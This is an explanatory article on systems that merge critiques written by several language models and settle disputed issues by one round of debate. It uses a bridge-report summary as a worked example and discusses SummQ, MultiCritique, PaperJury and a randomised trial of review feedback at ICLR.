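# Merging Several AI Critiques into One and Settling Disputed Points by a Single Round of Debate

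## What the pipeline does and the argument for it

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can both produce work and criticise it. One model's criticism is often incomplete and sometimes wrong, so developers have begun to combine criticisms from several models. They give the same summary, program or paper to a few models, merge the criticisms into one list, and hold a short debate over the points that only one model raised. They then use the list to revise the work, train another model, or help a person check the work.

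### One summary, three reviewers

Suppose a model has summarised a long government report on bridge inspections, and the summary contains four real flaws. It gives the number of overdue inspections as 340 instead of 430, omits the transport agency's reply, attributes a recommendation to the wrong office, and gives 2023 as the end date of the inspection programme, which is still running.

A panel of three other models, called reviewers, now checks the summary against the report. Each reviewer writes a critique, which is made up of issues. An issue is a single claim that the work has a specific flaw at a specific place, such as "340 should be 430", and it can be false. Gusev's study of conference and journal reviews, *Twice-Told Critiques* (2026), uses almost the same unit, one problem that needs one fix.

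The reviewers first write their critiques without seeing one another's. Reviewer A points out the missing reply and the wrong figure. Reviewer B points out the missing reply but mistakenly claims that the summary misdates the report. Reviewer C points out the missing reply and the wrong office. Three of these six issues are the same, so merging them produces a single list of four, called the merged feedback.

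The pipeline then sorts the issues into agreed and contested. An issue is agreed if at least a set number of reviewers, usually two, raised it independently; otherwise it is contested. Here the missing reply is agreed, while the figure, the date and the office are contested. The word "contested" is slightly misleading because it covers issues that other reviewers did not mention as well as issues they denied. Reviewers B and C, for example, did not mention the figure, but they never denied that it is wrong.

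The last step is one-turn adjudication. The reviewers exchange arguments once about each contested issue, and an adjudicator then immediately decides whether to keep or discard it. The adjudicator can be a separate model, the reviewers by vote, or a person. For example, Reviewer A might quote the table with the figure 430, and another reviewer might answer that 340 is correct for a different year. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) built a summarisation system called SummQ on this plan in *Learning to Summarize by Learning to Quiz* and tested it on government reports, among other texts.

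Precision and recall measure how good such a list is. Precision is the share of reported issues that are real flaws, and recall is the share of real flaws that someone reported. The usual baseline is a single judge, which is one model that evaluates the work alone in one pass. Reviewer A can serve as that baseline here.

| List | Issues | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A as single judge | 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 4 |
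| Agreed issues only | 1 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 4 |
| Everything in the merged feedback | 4 | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Merged feedback after faultless adjudication | 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 4 |

The adjudicator only removes issues, so it can't raise recall above what the critiques achieve. No critique mentions the false end date of the programme, so recall stays at three quarters even if every decision is right. It drops to one half if the adjudicator wrongly rejects the issue about the wrong figure.

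Much of the relevant research scores single verdicts, such as whether an answer is right or wrong, rather than lists. Deciding whether a contested issue is real is also a verdict, so these results bear on the adjudication step. They provide little evidence about whether a panel finds the flaws.

### What the list is for

The most direct use of the list is to revise the text. SummQ returns it to the models that write the summary. *PaperJury* (Wang, An and colleagues, 2026) does something similar for computer-science manuscripts, but it can drop an issue, fix it, or leave it to the author. The last option exists because some valid complaints call for a new experiment, which rewriting cannot supply. A false issue does immediate harm during revision, since the reviser may change a passage that was right.

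The list can also become training data. Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Critique With Multi-agent Feedback*, had four models criticise the same responses. GPT-4 then classified each claimed flaw by quality, merged the accurate ones and discarded or corrected the rest. They used the resulting 32,100 examples to train a much smaller model to write critiques. They used several critics because a model trained on one critic's output also learns that critic's mistakes. They left out debate because, in early trials, other critiques swayed the models too easily.

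The third use is oversight. As AI systems take on harder tasks, people become less able to check the results unaided, a problem called scalable oversight. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a model named CriticGPT to comment on code and gave its comments to paid human reviewers. They used one critic rather than a panel, but the same trade-off appeared, with longer critiques catching more of the known bugs and also containing more invented bugs and nitpicks. People working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer invented ones.

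### Where the parts came from

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) introduced debate to AI safety research in *AI safety via debate*. They proposed training two AI agents against each other. Both agents answer a question, then take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the winner. A judge who cannot tell whether an answer is right may still recognise a flaw once an opponent points it out. The opponent's criticism may itself be flawed, which the first agent can point out in turn. The argument depends on what they call the central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They left open whether this holds in any particular setting.

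Their example is a choice of holiday. Alice proposes Alaska, and Bob proposes Bali, which is warmer. Alice replies that the judge will not get a passport in time, and Bob answers that the expedited service takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped after Alice's reply would pick Alaska for a bad reason, so in this game the exchange continues until one side has nothing left to say that could change the judge's mind.

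One-turn adjudication stops earlier, after one objection. In the bridge example, the summary is the answer, the issue is a flaw in it, and the objection is a flaw in the issue. The adjudicator then decides. Stopping there affects how much the theory supports the pipeline. Irving and colleagues showed that, with perfect players and a judge capable only of quick computations, each further move widens the class of questions that debate can settle. Without debaters, the judge can handle only problems that are quick to solve (the class P). When the number of moves grows with the size of the question, debate can settle every problem solvable with a moderate amount of memory (PSPACE). They do argue that debates can be short, but they mean that a debate follows a single line of argument to its end, which one exchange may not do.

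Critique writing has a separate origin. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) trained models to point out errors in summaries. People looking for flaws found about 50% more of them when shown eight of these critiques at a time. Because they might have been accepting bad suggestions, the researchers also tested summaries in which the writer had deliberately hidden a flaw. Readers found the hidden flaw 45% of the time with assistance and 27% without. The writers of those summaries judged 71% of the assisted critiques valid, against 73% of the unassisted ones. Assistance therefore raised the recall of issues with almost no loss of precision.

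A year later, *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) used the word "debate" for a different procedure, in which several copies of a model answer a question, read each other's answers and then revise their own, usually for two rounds. On arithmetic problems, three copies reached 81.8% accuracy this way, compared with 67.0% for one copy alone and 69.0% for a majority vote without discussion. The study scored answers, not lists of issues. The models were rather "agreeable" and nearly always converged, but prompts that made them more stubborn led to longer debates and better final answers.

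*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) distinguishes two meanings of "debate". In debate before a judge, opponents argue and a third party decides. Neither opponent needs to change position, and the main risk is that the judge wrongly sides with the more persuasive one. In debate among peers, there is no judge, and the participants read one another's responses and move towards a common answer. A model with the right answer may then give it up because the others disagree.

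Pipelines for contested issues borrow from both kinds of debate. In PaperJury, much as in a courtroom, one model defends the manuscript and a separate jury decides. In SummQ, the reviewers argue about an issue and then vote on it themselves, so each is both advocate and judge and votes after hearing the others. Evidence about one kind of debate doesn't automatically apply to the other.

### The argument in four premises

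Why should all this beat one good model working alone? The argument needs four premises:

1. Several reviewers find more real flaws than one.
2. Independent agreement is a sign that an issue is real.
3. The contested issues are a mixture of real and false ones, and a short argument brings out evidence that separates them.
4. The adjudicator can recognise that evidence.

The claim that more reviewers find more problems is the best supported of these. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, asked 45 scientists to rate 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. One AI reviewer raised 26.9% of the criticisms that human reviewers had made, and three together raised 46.3%. Of the human criticisms that the scientists rated correct, significant and well supported, one AI reviewer raised 36.3% and three raised 59.2%. Three reviewers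 who each raised 26.9% of all the human criticisms independently would together raise about 61%. The actual figure is lower because the models' criticisms overlapped.

Something similar may be happening in ordinary peer review. Gusev found that in the 2027 cycle of ICLR, a machine-learning conference, a third review of a paper raised on average 5.46 problems that the other two had not, down from 6.12 in the 2026 cycle. A typical review raises about seven problems, so most of those in a third review are still new. These figures count every problem raised, whether or not it is real, and the reviews are a mixture of human and machine-assisted writing.

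Replacing a weak reviewer may uncover more flaws than adding another. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers and gave three leading models the same prompt. The share of errors detected differed by about 50 percentage points between the best and worst models.

The Condorcet jury theorem gives a formal basis for treating agreement as a sign of truth. If judges answer a yes-or-no question independently, and each is right more than half the time, adding judges makes a majority vote more accurate. For example, if three judges are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right 78% of the time. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (2026) applies the theorem to models that decide which studies belong in a literature review, and warns that using several models is pointless if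 they make the same mistakes.

The arithmetic is slightly different for issue lists, because a reviewer who doesn't mention an issue hasn't necessarily rejected it. Suppose each reviewer would raise an issue with probability 0.30 if it were real and 0.05 if it were false. Each reviewer who raises it multiplies the odds that it is real by 6 (0.30 divided by 0.05), while each silent reviewer multiplies them by about 0.74 (0.70 divided by 0.95). If two of three reviewers raise the issue, the odds rise about 27-fold. If only one does, they still rise about threefold. With these invented numbers, agreement is strong evidence that an issue is real, and a contested issue is still worth debating.

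The multiplication is valid only if the reviewers err independently, which models with similar training may not do. Kim and colleagues found little evidence that agreement makes a criticism more likely to be correct. AI criticisms that a human reviewer had also made were correct 84.4% of the time, and those that no human had made were correct 81.8% of the time, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. However, they compared a model with a person rather than two models, and most of the criticisms were correct, so there was little variation for agreement to predict. This premise is still riskier than the others because agreed issues skip the debate, so no later step can catch a mistake that two reviewers share.

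Contested issues are probably a mixture, so discarding them all would lose real flaws and keeping them all could fill the list with false alarms. The 81.8% figure shows that an issue raised by only one reviewer can easily be real. Wang and colleagues compared PaperJury with an unrestrained generator that examined every part of a manuscript from many angles. The generator found 72% of the major issues on an expert panel's list, the highest recall in the test, but only 34% of what it reported matched that list. Precision rose to 51% once experts also credited valid issues missing from the list.

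It is harder to establish whether a short argument can tell them apart. When the PaperJury team replaced its trial with a single pass of judgement, agreement between the system's verdicts and experts' fell from 0.881 to 0.728 on six papers. No other component affected the verdicts as much. But the trial consists of a defence and a jury, and the team removed both at once, so it is unclear whether the arguments or the extra votes had improved agreement. Elasky and colleagues offer some support for using a short argument. In their tests of verdicts on code and logic puzzles, one independent critique brought most of the benefit of debate, and further rebuttals made no measurable difference.

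If verifying a bug is easier than finding one, as Saunders and colleagues assume, even a fairly weak adjudicator could settle the disputed points. The evidence for this is mixed. Elasky and colleagues paired stronger models with weaker judges and compared debate with a baseline in which the answer's author defended it unopposed. Debate improved the judges' verdicts in three of five pairings and made no difference in the other two. It helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the two pairings where debate didn't help, the judge tended to summarise the critic's objection instead of testing it.

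People may be better than weaker models at correcting their judgments after reading a debate. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), human judges chose between two statements about an unfamiliar technology, read a debate, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Of the model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop just short of statistical significance. Each debater had three turns and an assigned side, so the exchange was longer and more adversarial than one-turn adjudication.

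The kind of issue probably matters as well. An adjudicator who can check the right table in the bridge report needs little judgement to choose between 340 and 430. Deciding whether the summary overstates the inspectors' confidence takes more judgement, because no table gives the answer. The pairings in which debate helped all involved problems whose answers a program could check.

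## Merging several critiques into one list

Merging was easy in the bridge example because all three reviewers described the missing reply the same way. Real reviewers word the same flaw differently. Suppose Reviewer A writes that the summary leaves out the agency's reply, Reviewer B writes that the agency disputed the findings and the summary never mentions it, and Reviewer C writes that the summary is one-sided. A and B describe the same flaw. C probably does too, but might be objecting to the summary's tone, which adding the reply wouldn't fix.

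If a model lists these comments separately, it produces six issues, five of them real. Precision rises from 3 of 4 to 5 of 6, although nobody has found anything new. Each comment also seems to come from only one reviewer, so the pipeline debates the same flaw three times.

Merging too much does more harm than merging too little. Reviewer A's correct claim about the figure 340 and Reviewer B's false claim about the report's date could become a single issue, "the summary gets numbers and dates wrong". The reviser then can't tell which number to change. The issue also appears to have two supporters, which is usually enough to skip the debate, so B's false claim goes unchallenged.

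### When two comments are the same issue

The simplest test for duplicates is whether two comments refer to the same place. *DeputyDev* (2025) describes a code-review tool that collects comments from several AI agents and summarises those on the same line into one. Matching by line takes little compute, but it can merge comments about different bugs on one line and miss duplicates when a bug affects several lines. It also helps little with omissions, such as the missing reply, because they have no line of their own.

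*AACR-Bench* (2026), a code-review benchmark, matches comments by meaning instead. A language model compares comments two at a time to determine whether they express the same concern or suggestion. However, one comment may match two others that don't match each other. For example, if the second paragraph of the bridge summary contains both the figure 340 and the false end date, "the numbers in the second paragraph are wrong" matches both "340 should be 430" and "the programme did not end in 2023". Those two comments describe different flaws, but a program that joins every matching pair would put all three comments in one group.

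A third approach compares the revisions that the comments lead to. In *Improving LLM-Based Go Code Review through Issue-List Generation and Context Augmentation* (2026), a model revises the code in response to each comment, and the pipeline drops any comment that changes nothing or leads to the same revision as another. In one case, this cut seven comments to three and moved the comment that matched the human reviewer's from fifth place to third.

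However, the outcome depends on how the reviser edits the text. A valid complaint that requires a new experiment might change nothing in the text, and the pipeline would then discard it. Two flaws in one sentence may also look identical if the reviser rewrites the whole sentence both times.

Ma, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Paper2Rebuttal*, published unusually explicit rules for merging. Their system, RebuttalAgent, helps authors answer the peer reviews of a paper. It merges comments that make the same basic objection and that the authors could answer with the same reasoning. The instructions include these cases:

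| Comments | Rule |
|---|---|
| One reviewer asks why the authors chose a certain loss function, and another wants the choice justified | Merge |
| Two reviewers ask for the same missing citation | Merge |
| One reviewer finds Section 3 hard to follow, and another doesn't understand the workflow of the method | Merge |
| One reviewer wants a comparison with baseline X, and another wants one with baseline Y | Keep apart |
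| One reviewer criticises the novelty, and another the writing | Keep apart |
| One sentence complains that the method is slow and also inaccurate | Split in two |

The first two cases are easy to merge, since one answer addresses both critiques. Merging the critiques of Section 3 is riskier, because one may be about hard-to-follow prose and the other about a missing step, and clearer sentences would fix only the first problem.

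The two baselines must stay separate on the list because each requires its own experiment. But both reviewers think the paper compares its method with too few others, and separating their requests hides that agreement. A pipeline that counts how many reviewers support each item would record two contested issues where there is arguably one agreed issue. The right level of detail therefore depends on whether the list is a set of tasks for a reviser or a record of what the reviewers agree on.

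Ma and colleagues list each merged issue with the reviewers' exact words, the name of each reviewer, the relevant part of the paper and a priority. Anyone who doubts a merge can read the quotations and undo it, so a bad merge does less harm. A second model call is given the rules again and checks the list, mainly for omissions.

The researchers measured the quality of the finished rebuttals, not the accuracy of the merged lists. A model scored each rebuttal from 0 to 5 on nine criteria. When they gave the system the raw reviews instead of a structured list, the score for covering the reviewers' points barely changed, from 4.51 to 4.49, while the score for answering the question the reviewer had asked fell from 4.88 to 4.71. This test removed both splitting and merging, so the small loss could come from either.

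### Selecting, keeping everything and rewriting

Once a model has matched two comments, it can keep the better one, keep both, or write a new one.

Selecting the better version keeps a comment that a reviewer actually made, but it can lose details. If Reviewer A gives the page where the agency's reply appears and Reviewer B explains why the reply matters, keeping only one comment loses either the page number or the explanation. The model may also choose the more fluent version even when the other is more accurate.

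Taking the union of the critiques keeps every real issue they found, but also every false one and every duplicate. The study of Go code combined a list of comments written with extra code context and a list written without it. The union resolved about 35 more test cases than the first list alone, but left an average of 7.2 comments per case, so the researchers added the pruning step. DeputyDev trims its union by asking each agent how confident it is in each comment and removing comments that score below a threshold. This works only if the agents are less confident when they are wrong than when they are right.

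Rewriting can combine one critique's page number with another's explanation. *SWR-Bench* (2025) applies this to whole code reviews by having a model turn several independent reviews into a single, better one. The researchers tried this because different models, and even different runs of the same model, had found different real problems.

The new text may contain a claim that no reviewer made. For example, a model merging the comments on the bridge summary might write that the agency "rejected all the findings", when Reviewer B said only that the agency disputed them. A rewrite can also hide a disagreement. If one reviewer says that 340 is wrong and another says that it is right, the model may side with one of them without giving a reason.

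*DeepCritic* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) merges two critiques into one text meant to read as a single train of thought. The goal was to teach a small model to check mathematical solutions carefully and to question its own first judgement. A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, first criticised one step of a solution. It then wrote a second critique, which either checked the step by another method or looked for mistakes in the first critique. Finally, it merged the two, under instructions that forbade phrases such as "the original critique" and asked for reflective, transitional wording.

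It was safe to favour the second critique in the merged text because people had already labelled each step as right or wrong. The researchers generated 16 second critiques per step and kept one whose verdict agreed with the label. In the resulting data, the second critique corrected the first on 1,303 of 27,806 steps. The first critique missed the error in about 14% of the faulty steps and wrongly objected to about 3% of the sound ones. A pipeline that reviews a summary or a paper has no such labels when it merges critiques, so it can't use this method to choose between conflicting comments.

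### MultiCritique, step by step

MultiCritique, a 2024 system by Lan and colleagues, combines selection and rewriting. Its models are now old, but the researchers documented and tested each stage in detail.

The pipeline starts with 10,700 user requests and three responses to each, chosen to differ in quality. Before the critiques, GPT-4 describes the task, lists criteria for a good response and, except for mathematics and code, writes a reference answer. The researchers number the sentences of each response so that reviewers can cite specific ones.

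GPT-4, Claude-1-instant, Qwen-1.5-72B-Chat and InternLM2-20B-Chat then criticise the response separately. Each issue they raise includes the location, a description of the flaw, a suggested revision, the criterion it violates and its severity. One part of an issue can therefore be accepted and another rejected, for example when a model has found a real flaw but suggested a bad revision.

Next, GPT-4 reads all four critiques together and puts every issue into one of seven categories. Human annotators had given each category a penalty:

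| Category | Penalty |
|---|---|
| The issue is correct and helpful | 0 |
| The severity is wrong | 1 |
| The suggestion is reasonable but wouldn't improve the response | 1 |
| The criterion is wrong | 2 |
| The description of the flaw is inaccurate | 4 |
| The suggested revision is wrong or adds a new problem | 4 |
| The passage has no such flaw | 5 |

At this stage, a correct issue keeps its good grade even if another model has already raised it. GPT-4 removes duplicates later, when it writes the final list. It combines issues about the same sentence but must keep different kinds of flaw in separate entries, which avoids the worst failure of matching issues by location alone. It also repairs a faulty issue if the corrected version would add something new to the list, though the repair, like any rewrite, can introduce a new mistake.

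The researchers trained the smaller model, InternLM2-7B-Chat, on the final lists. They then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for better outputs. This required pairs of critiques in which one was clearly better. To make the pairs, they added up the penalties in each original critique, gave the merged critique a total of 0, and paired critiques whose totals differed by more than 5.

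This total penalizes false issues but not missed ones, so a critique that reports no flaws at all also scores 0. The researchers were concerned instead that GPT-4's classifications might be wrong, but the check they added helps with both problems. Four small models each revised the response eight times using each critique, and a separate scoring model rated the results. For math problems, the check was whether the revised answer was correct. The researchers kept a pair only if the supposedly better critique also led to better revisions on average, which left 19,700 pairs.

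On CriticEval, where GPT-4 rates the text of critiques from 1 to 10, training on the merged critiques raised the small model's score from 3.73 to 5.71, and reinforcement learning raised it to 6.07. GPT-4-Turbo scored 7.90. CriticBench tests only whether the critic can tell right answers from wrong ones. The small model's F1 score there, which combines precision and recall, rose from 24.71 to 75.15 after training on the merged critiques and to 75.66 after reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning thus improved the written critiques more than the verdicts.

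However, most of this gain came from training on good critiques of any origin. When the researchers trained the same small model on one reviewer's critiques at a time, GPT-4's gave a CriticEval score of 5.07, compared with 5.17 for the merged critiques. Merging made a clearer difference to revisions of mathematics and code, of which 20.9% were correct with the critic trained on merged critiques and 18.4% with the one trained on GPT-4's. The other three reviewers seem to have helped a little.

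The revision check mattered more. Without it, reinforcement learning lowered the model's CriticEval score from 5.71 to 4.84, apparently because GPT-4's penalties alone were too unreliable to train on. Even with the check, the share of correct revisions in mathematics and code stayed at about 19% after reinforcement learning.

Lan and colleagues ruled out discussion among the reviewers partly because it would have cost more and slowed the work. They also worried that, because models are easily swayed, the four critiques might end up reflecting only one or two reviewers' opinions. They reported no figures from their early trials. They found that GPT-4, reading all the critiques at once, could use correct ones to fix mistakes in others.

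The method therefore relies heavily on GPT-4, which wrote the criteria and the reference answers, served as one of the four reviewers, graded all four reviewers' issues, including its own, wrote the merged list, and later rated the trained critic on CriticEval. A misinterpretation of a request by GPT-4 could affect every stage. The researchers chose it because earlier studies had found that no other model could grade critiques well. The revision check used other models, but the researchers applied it only to the pairs for reinforcement learning, so it could not remove errors from the merged critiques used in the first stage.

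### Critic training since then

Later work has judged critiques less by another model's opinion and more by whether they are right or useful. Yang and colleagues, for example, rewarded their critic only when it correctly identified the first wrong step in a solution or correctly reported that there was none. The original 7-billion-parameter model scored 34.1 on a measure that gives equal weight to sound and faulty solutions. Training on about 4,500 merged critiques raised this to 54.1, and reinforcement learning with human labels raised it to 67.1, above GPT-4o's 58.2. When a program estimated the labels instead, the critic reached 63.5.

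The critic also helped a model ten times its size, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, revise its answers to a set of competition problems, raising its accuracy from 77% to 82%. The revisions corrected 7% of the answers and changed 2% from right to wrong. Because this critic stops at the first error, the results concern its verdicts and provide little evidence about whether it would find every flaw in a long text.

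A correct verdict doesn't guarantee useful advice, so *Critique-RL* (2025) trains a critic in two stages to give both. It assumes that no answer key or other outside checker is available when the critic is used, as is usual for summaries and papers.

*Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) trains a critic for a particular writer and bases its reward on the whole sequence of first draft, critique and revision. The researchers argue that an excellent critique can be too difficult for the writer to act on, and that a good final draft doesn't prove that the critique helped. They train critic and writer in turn, so that the advice continues to suit the writer's ability as it changes. By this standard, the best merged list for one reviser may be too long or too demanding for another.

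*No More Stale Feedback* (2026) also updates the critic during training, alongside an agent that carries out tasks. The critic receives the official score for each attempt and may make at most two suggestions. This keeps the feedback consistent and easy to follow, but the critic can't raise a third real problem until another attempt.

In machine-learning research, finding out whether an idea works means running the experiment, which can be expensive. *Verify Less, Evolve More* (2026) trains a critic on ideas whose results are known, then tests it as the only source of reward for a model that proposes new ideas. The critic's judgements remained useful for training the model without further experiments, most clearly on a graph-generation task.

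All of these methods train a single critic, but their measure could also be used to test merged feedback. A reviser would work once from each critique alone and once from the merged list, and the researchers would compare the results. Lan and colleagues came close to this when they compared training data, but they tested critics trained on merged lists instead of the lists themselves.

### A randomised study of 20,000 reviews

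The machine-learning conference ICLR used a merging system on a large scale in 2025. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, built it to comment on peer reviews, not on the papers. It prompted human reviewers to make vague criticisms more specific, pointed out passages that might already answer their questions, and suggested rephrasing unprofessional remarks.

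The system made five calls to the same model, Claude Sonnet 3.5. Two calls with identical instructions each read the paper and the review and wrote a list of suggestions. The researchers used two, hoping for more varied feedback. A third call, the aggregator, merged the lists. It kept the better version of any suggestion that appeared in similar form in both. If a suggestion appeared in only one list, the aggregator kept it only if it judged it essential, in effect settling the contested points by itself without any debate.

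Matching was easier here than in the bridge example because each suggestion included the exact sentence of the review it concerned, so the aggregator could immediately detect when both lists addressed the same sentence.

A fourth call checked facts and quotations and removed trivial suggestions, and a fifth put the list into the required format. Four automatic tests then checked that the feedback offered more than praise, addressed the reviewer instead of the paper's authors, didn't just repeat the review, and had the right format. If the feedback failed, the system started over. After a second failure, the reviewer received no feedback.

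The researchers randomly assigned 22,467 reviews to the system and 22,364 to a control group. In the first group, 18,946 reviews received feedback, 2,692 needed none, and 829 had feedback that failed the tests. Reviewers could ignore the suggestions, which only they and the conference's program chairs could see. The suggestions played no part in acceptance decisions.

Among reviewers who received feedback, 26.6% changed their review by more than a few characters, compared with 9.4% of the control group. This comparison slightly exaggerates the effect because the first figure excludes reviews that were already good enough to need no feedback. Even if none of those reviews had changed, the rate for the whole feedback group would be 22%.

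Assigning reviews to the system made them 14 words longer on average. Authors' replies to those reviews were 6% longer, and reviewers' answers to the authors were 5.5% longer. Acceptance rates were 32.3% for papers with at least one assigned review and 30.8% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

Length is a poor measure of quality, so two AI researchers compared 100 revised reviews with the originals without knowing which was which. They preferred the revised version 89% of the time. But the sample included only reviews in which the reviewer had adopted more than 60% of the suggestions, and most reviewers changed nothing. Reviewers adopted about 18% of all suggestions, based on classifications by a model whose labels matched human labels in 92% of test cases.

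The study provides good evidence that the system as a whole changed what reviewers wrote. It doesn't show how much merging contributed, because the control group received no feedback and no group received suggestions from a single writer. During development, the researchers found that one call could not both write good feedback and format it correctly, but the later checks may have solved that problem without a second writer.

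The strict checks also required the system to be certain, and to quote the relevant passage exactly, before it could point out that a reviewer had misread the paper. Thakkar and colleagues found that it rarely pointed out misreadings as a result, and that the great majority of its suggestions dealt with vague comments.

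## Sorting issues into agreed and contested

When a suggestion appeared in only one of ICLR's two lists, the aggregator alone decided whether to keep it. In SummQ, the summarisation system tested on government reports, the reviewers make that decision.

### How SummQ reviews a summary

In each cycle of SummQ, a group of models called generators drafts a summary, and another group writes a quiz of 30 questions about the source document. Reviewers check both, and a model called the examinee answers the quiz using only the summary. A wrong answer suggests that the summary has omitted or distorted something. The generators then redraft with this feedback. The system stops when no complaints remain or it reaches its cycle limit.

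The review of a summary has four steps:

1. Each reviewer independently compares the summary with the source. The summary must contain at least 90% of the key facts needed for the quiz, contradict nothing in the source, stay within a length limit and be clear. A reviewer with no complaints answers "PASS". Otherwise it writes one line per problem, giving a category and a short description.
2. The system counts how many reviewers raised each issue. It accepts the agreed issues, those that at least two reviewers raised, without debate.
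3. Every reviewer argues for or against each contested issue, using evidence from the source and the summary. The reviewers then vote, and a majority decides.
4. The system returns the agreed issues together with the contested issues that won their vote.

In their main experiments, Wang and colleagues used three models for each of the four jobs (writing the summary, reviewing the summary, writing the quiz and reviewing the quiz), with one round of debate and three cycles. Every model was OpenAI's GPT-4o. The three reviewers of a summary also had the same instructions, so their reviews differed only because the model's output varies from run to run.

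The second step depends on solving the matching problem from the previous section. The algorithm counts an issue as agreed if it appears on two reviewers' lists, but the reviewers write in their own words. The paper includes the prompts for annotating, merging and debating, but none for deciding whether two entries describe the same flaw.

How strictly claims are matched can considerably change how much agreement is found. In *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied 298 papers that two separate committees had reviewed for NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. Only 11.9% of one committee's claims exactly restated a claim by the other, but 34.3% made the same point at some level of detail. A strict matcher would have found about a third as much agreement as a loose one.

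If the system used the prompt as printed, the single round of debate in the third step collected three separate opinions, and no reviewer saw another's argument before voting. The prompt gives a reviewer the source, the quiz, the summary and the alleged issue, and requires a one-line reply that starts with KEEP or DISCARD and adds a brief justification. The algorithm places the vote after the arguments, but the prompt has no space for the other reviewers' arguments.

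### Silence and denial

In the bridge example, only Reviewer A claims that the figure 340 should be 430. Reviewer B may never have checked the figure, or may have found 340 in a table for a different year and wrongly concluded that it was correct. B's critique looks the same either way, because reviewers list only flaws. SummQ instructs its reviewers to leave out any category without a problem. Reviewers therefore have no way to record a denial in the first round, and the contested issues include both those that others overlooked and those that others would reject.

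An invented example shows how much information this loses. Suppose that reviewers could make four false complaints for every real flaw, and that each reviewer raises a given real flaw with probability 0.5 and a given false complaint with probability 0.1. If one reviewer raises an issue and two don't mention it, the chance that it is real is about 28%. If the other two had instead each checked the issue and rejected it, and such checks are right 80% of the time, the chance would be only 7%, but SummQ would send the issue to the same debate in both cases.

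When only one human peer reviewer raises an issue, the other reviewers have usually just not mentioned it, rather than disputed it. The papers that Liu and colleagues studied typically had seven or eight reviewers, who together raised 27 distinct issues per paper, 81% of which no second reviewer mentioned. Copies of a single model also find different problems. In *SWR-Bench*, five runs of one model on the same code changes had only 27 correctly identified problems in common.

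The number of lone issues also gives a rough idea of how many issues nobody has raised yet. Ecologists use the same reasoning to estimate how many species a survey has missed. If they saw many species only once, there are probably more that they never saw. Liu and colleagues used this method to estimate that further reviewers would eventually raise about 90 issues on a typical paper, counting both real and false ones.

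A panel can measure disagreement directly if every member rules on every item. Zubeldia and colleagues used this method to determine whether AI reviewers had detected the errors planted in their test papers. Three judge models from different companies judged each error. They were unanimous in 93.5% of 4,084 cases and split two to one in the rest. The judges also reported their confidence. About 35% of cases were sent to a single judge with the full paper for another check, mostly because the panel's confidence was low rather than because its members disagreed. That judge confirmed the panel's majority 92% of the time.

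The high agreement is unsurprising, because the judges only had to check whether a review mentioned a known error. Reviewers searching for unknown flaws have no list of issues to judge until they have all written their critiques. In SummQ, the reviewers do not all take a position on a contested issue until the vote.

### What a lone reviewer needs

A majority in a panel of three is two votes, so if Reviewer A stands by its claim about the figure, the claim needs the support of B or C, neither of whom raised it. A contested issue therefore needs two supporters, as an agreed issue does. But B and C now have a specific claim to check, and recognising a flaw may be easier than finding one.

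Suppose B and C each vote to keep an issue with probability *q*, independently of each other. The issue then survives with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)². For 80% of real issues to survive, each must support a real issue about 55% of the time. For no more than 20% of false issues to survive, each can support a false one only about 11% of the time. Most real issues can therefore survive even if each reviewer misses many of them, but reviewers who agree too easily will let many false issues through. If each supports false issues 30% of the time, about half get through.

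SummQ's debate prompt doesn't identify who raised an issue, so Reviewer A may vote against its own. If all three reviewers judge the issue afresh, each must support real issues about 71% of the time for 80% of them to survive.

In larger panels, the two rules require different numbers of supporters. With five reviewers, SummQ still accepts an issue without debate if two of them raised it, but a contested issue needs three votes. An issue that two reviewers raised is therefore accepted even if the other three would have rejected it, while an issue that one reviewer raised and one other supports in the vote is discarded, although it also has two supporters.

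### A worked example

Suppose a long summary has 10 real flaws. Each reviewer has a 50% chance of finding each flaw and a 10% chance of raising each of 40 possible false alarms. The reviewers' successes and mistakes are independent. On average, a single reviewer reports 5 real issues and 4 false ones.

With three reviewers, the probability that at least two find a given flaw is 3 × 0.5² × 0.5 + 0.5³, or 0.5. The probability that exactly one finds it is 3 × 0.5 × 0.5², or 0.375. On average, 5 real issues are agreed, 3.75 are contested, and no reviewer finds the remaining 1.25. For a false alarm, the probabilities are 0.028 and 0.243, so on average 1.1 false alarms are agreed and 9.7 are contested.

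The last row of the table adds an adjudicator that keeps 80% of the real contested issues and 20% of the false ones.

| List | Real issues | False issues | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer alone | 5 | 4 | 56% | 50% |
| Everything from three reviewers | 8.75 | 10.8 | 45% | 88% |
| Agreed issues only | 5 | 1.1 | 82% | 50% |
| Agreed issues and those the adjudicator keeps | 8 | 3.1 | 72% | 80% |

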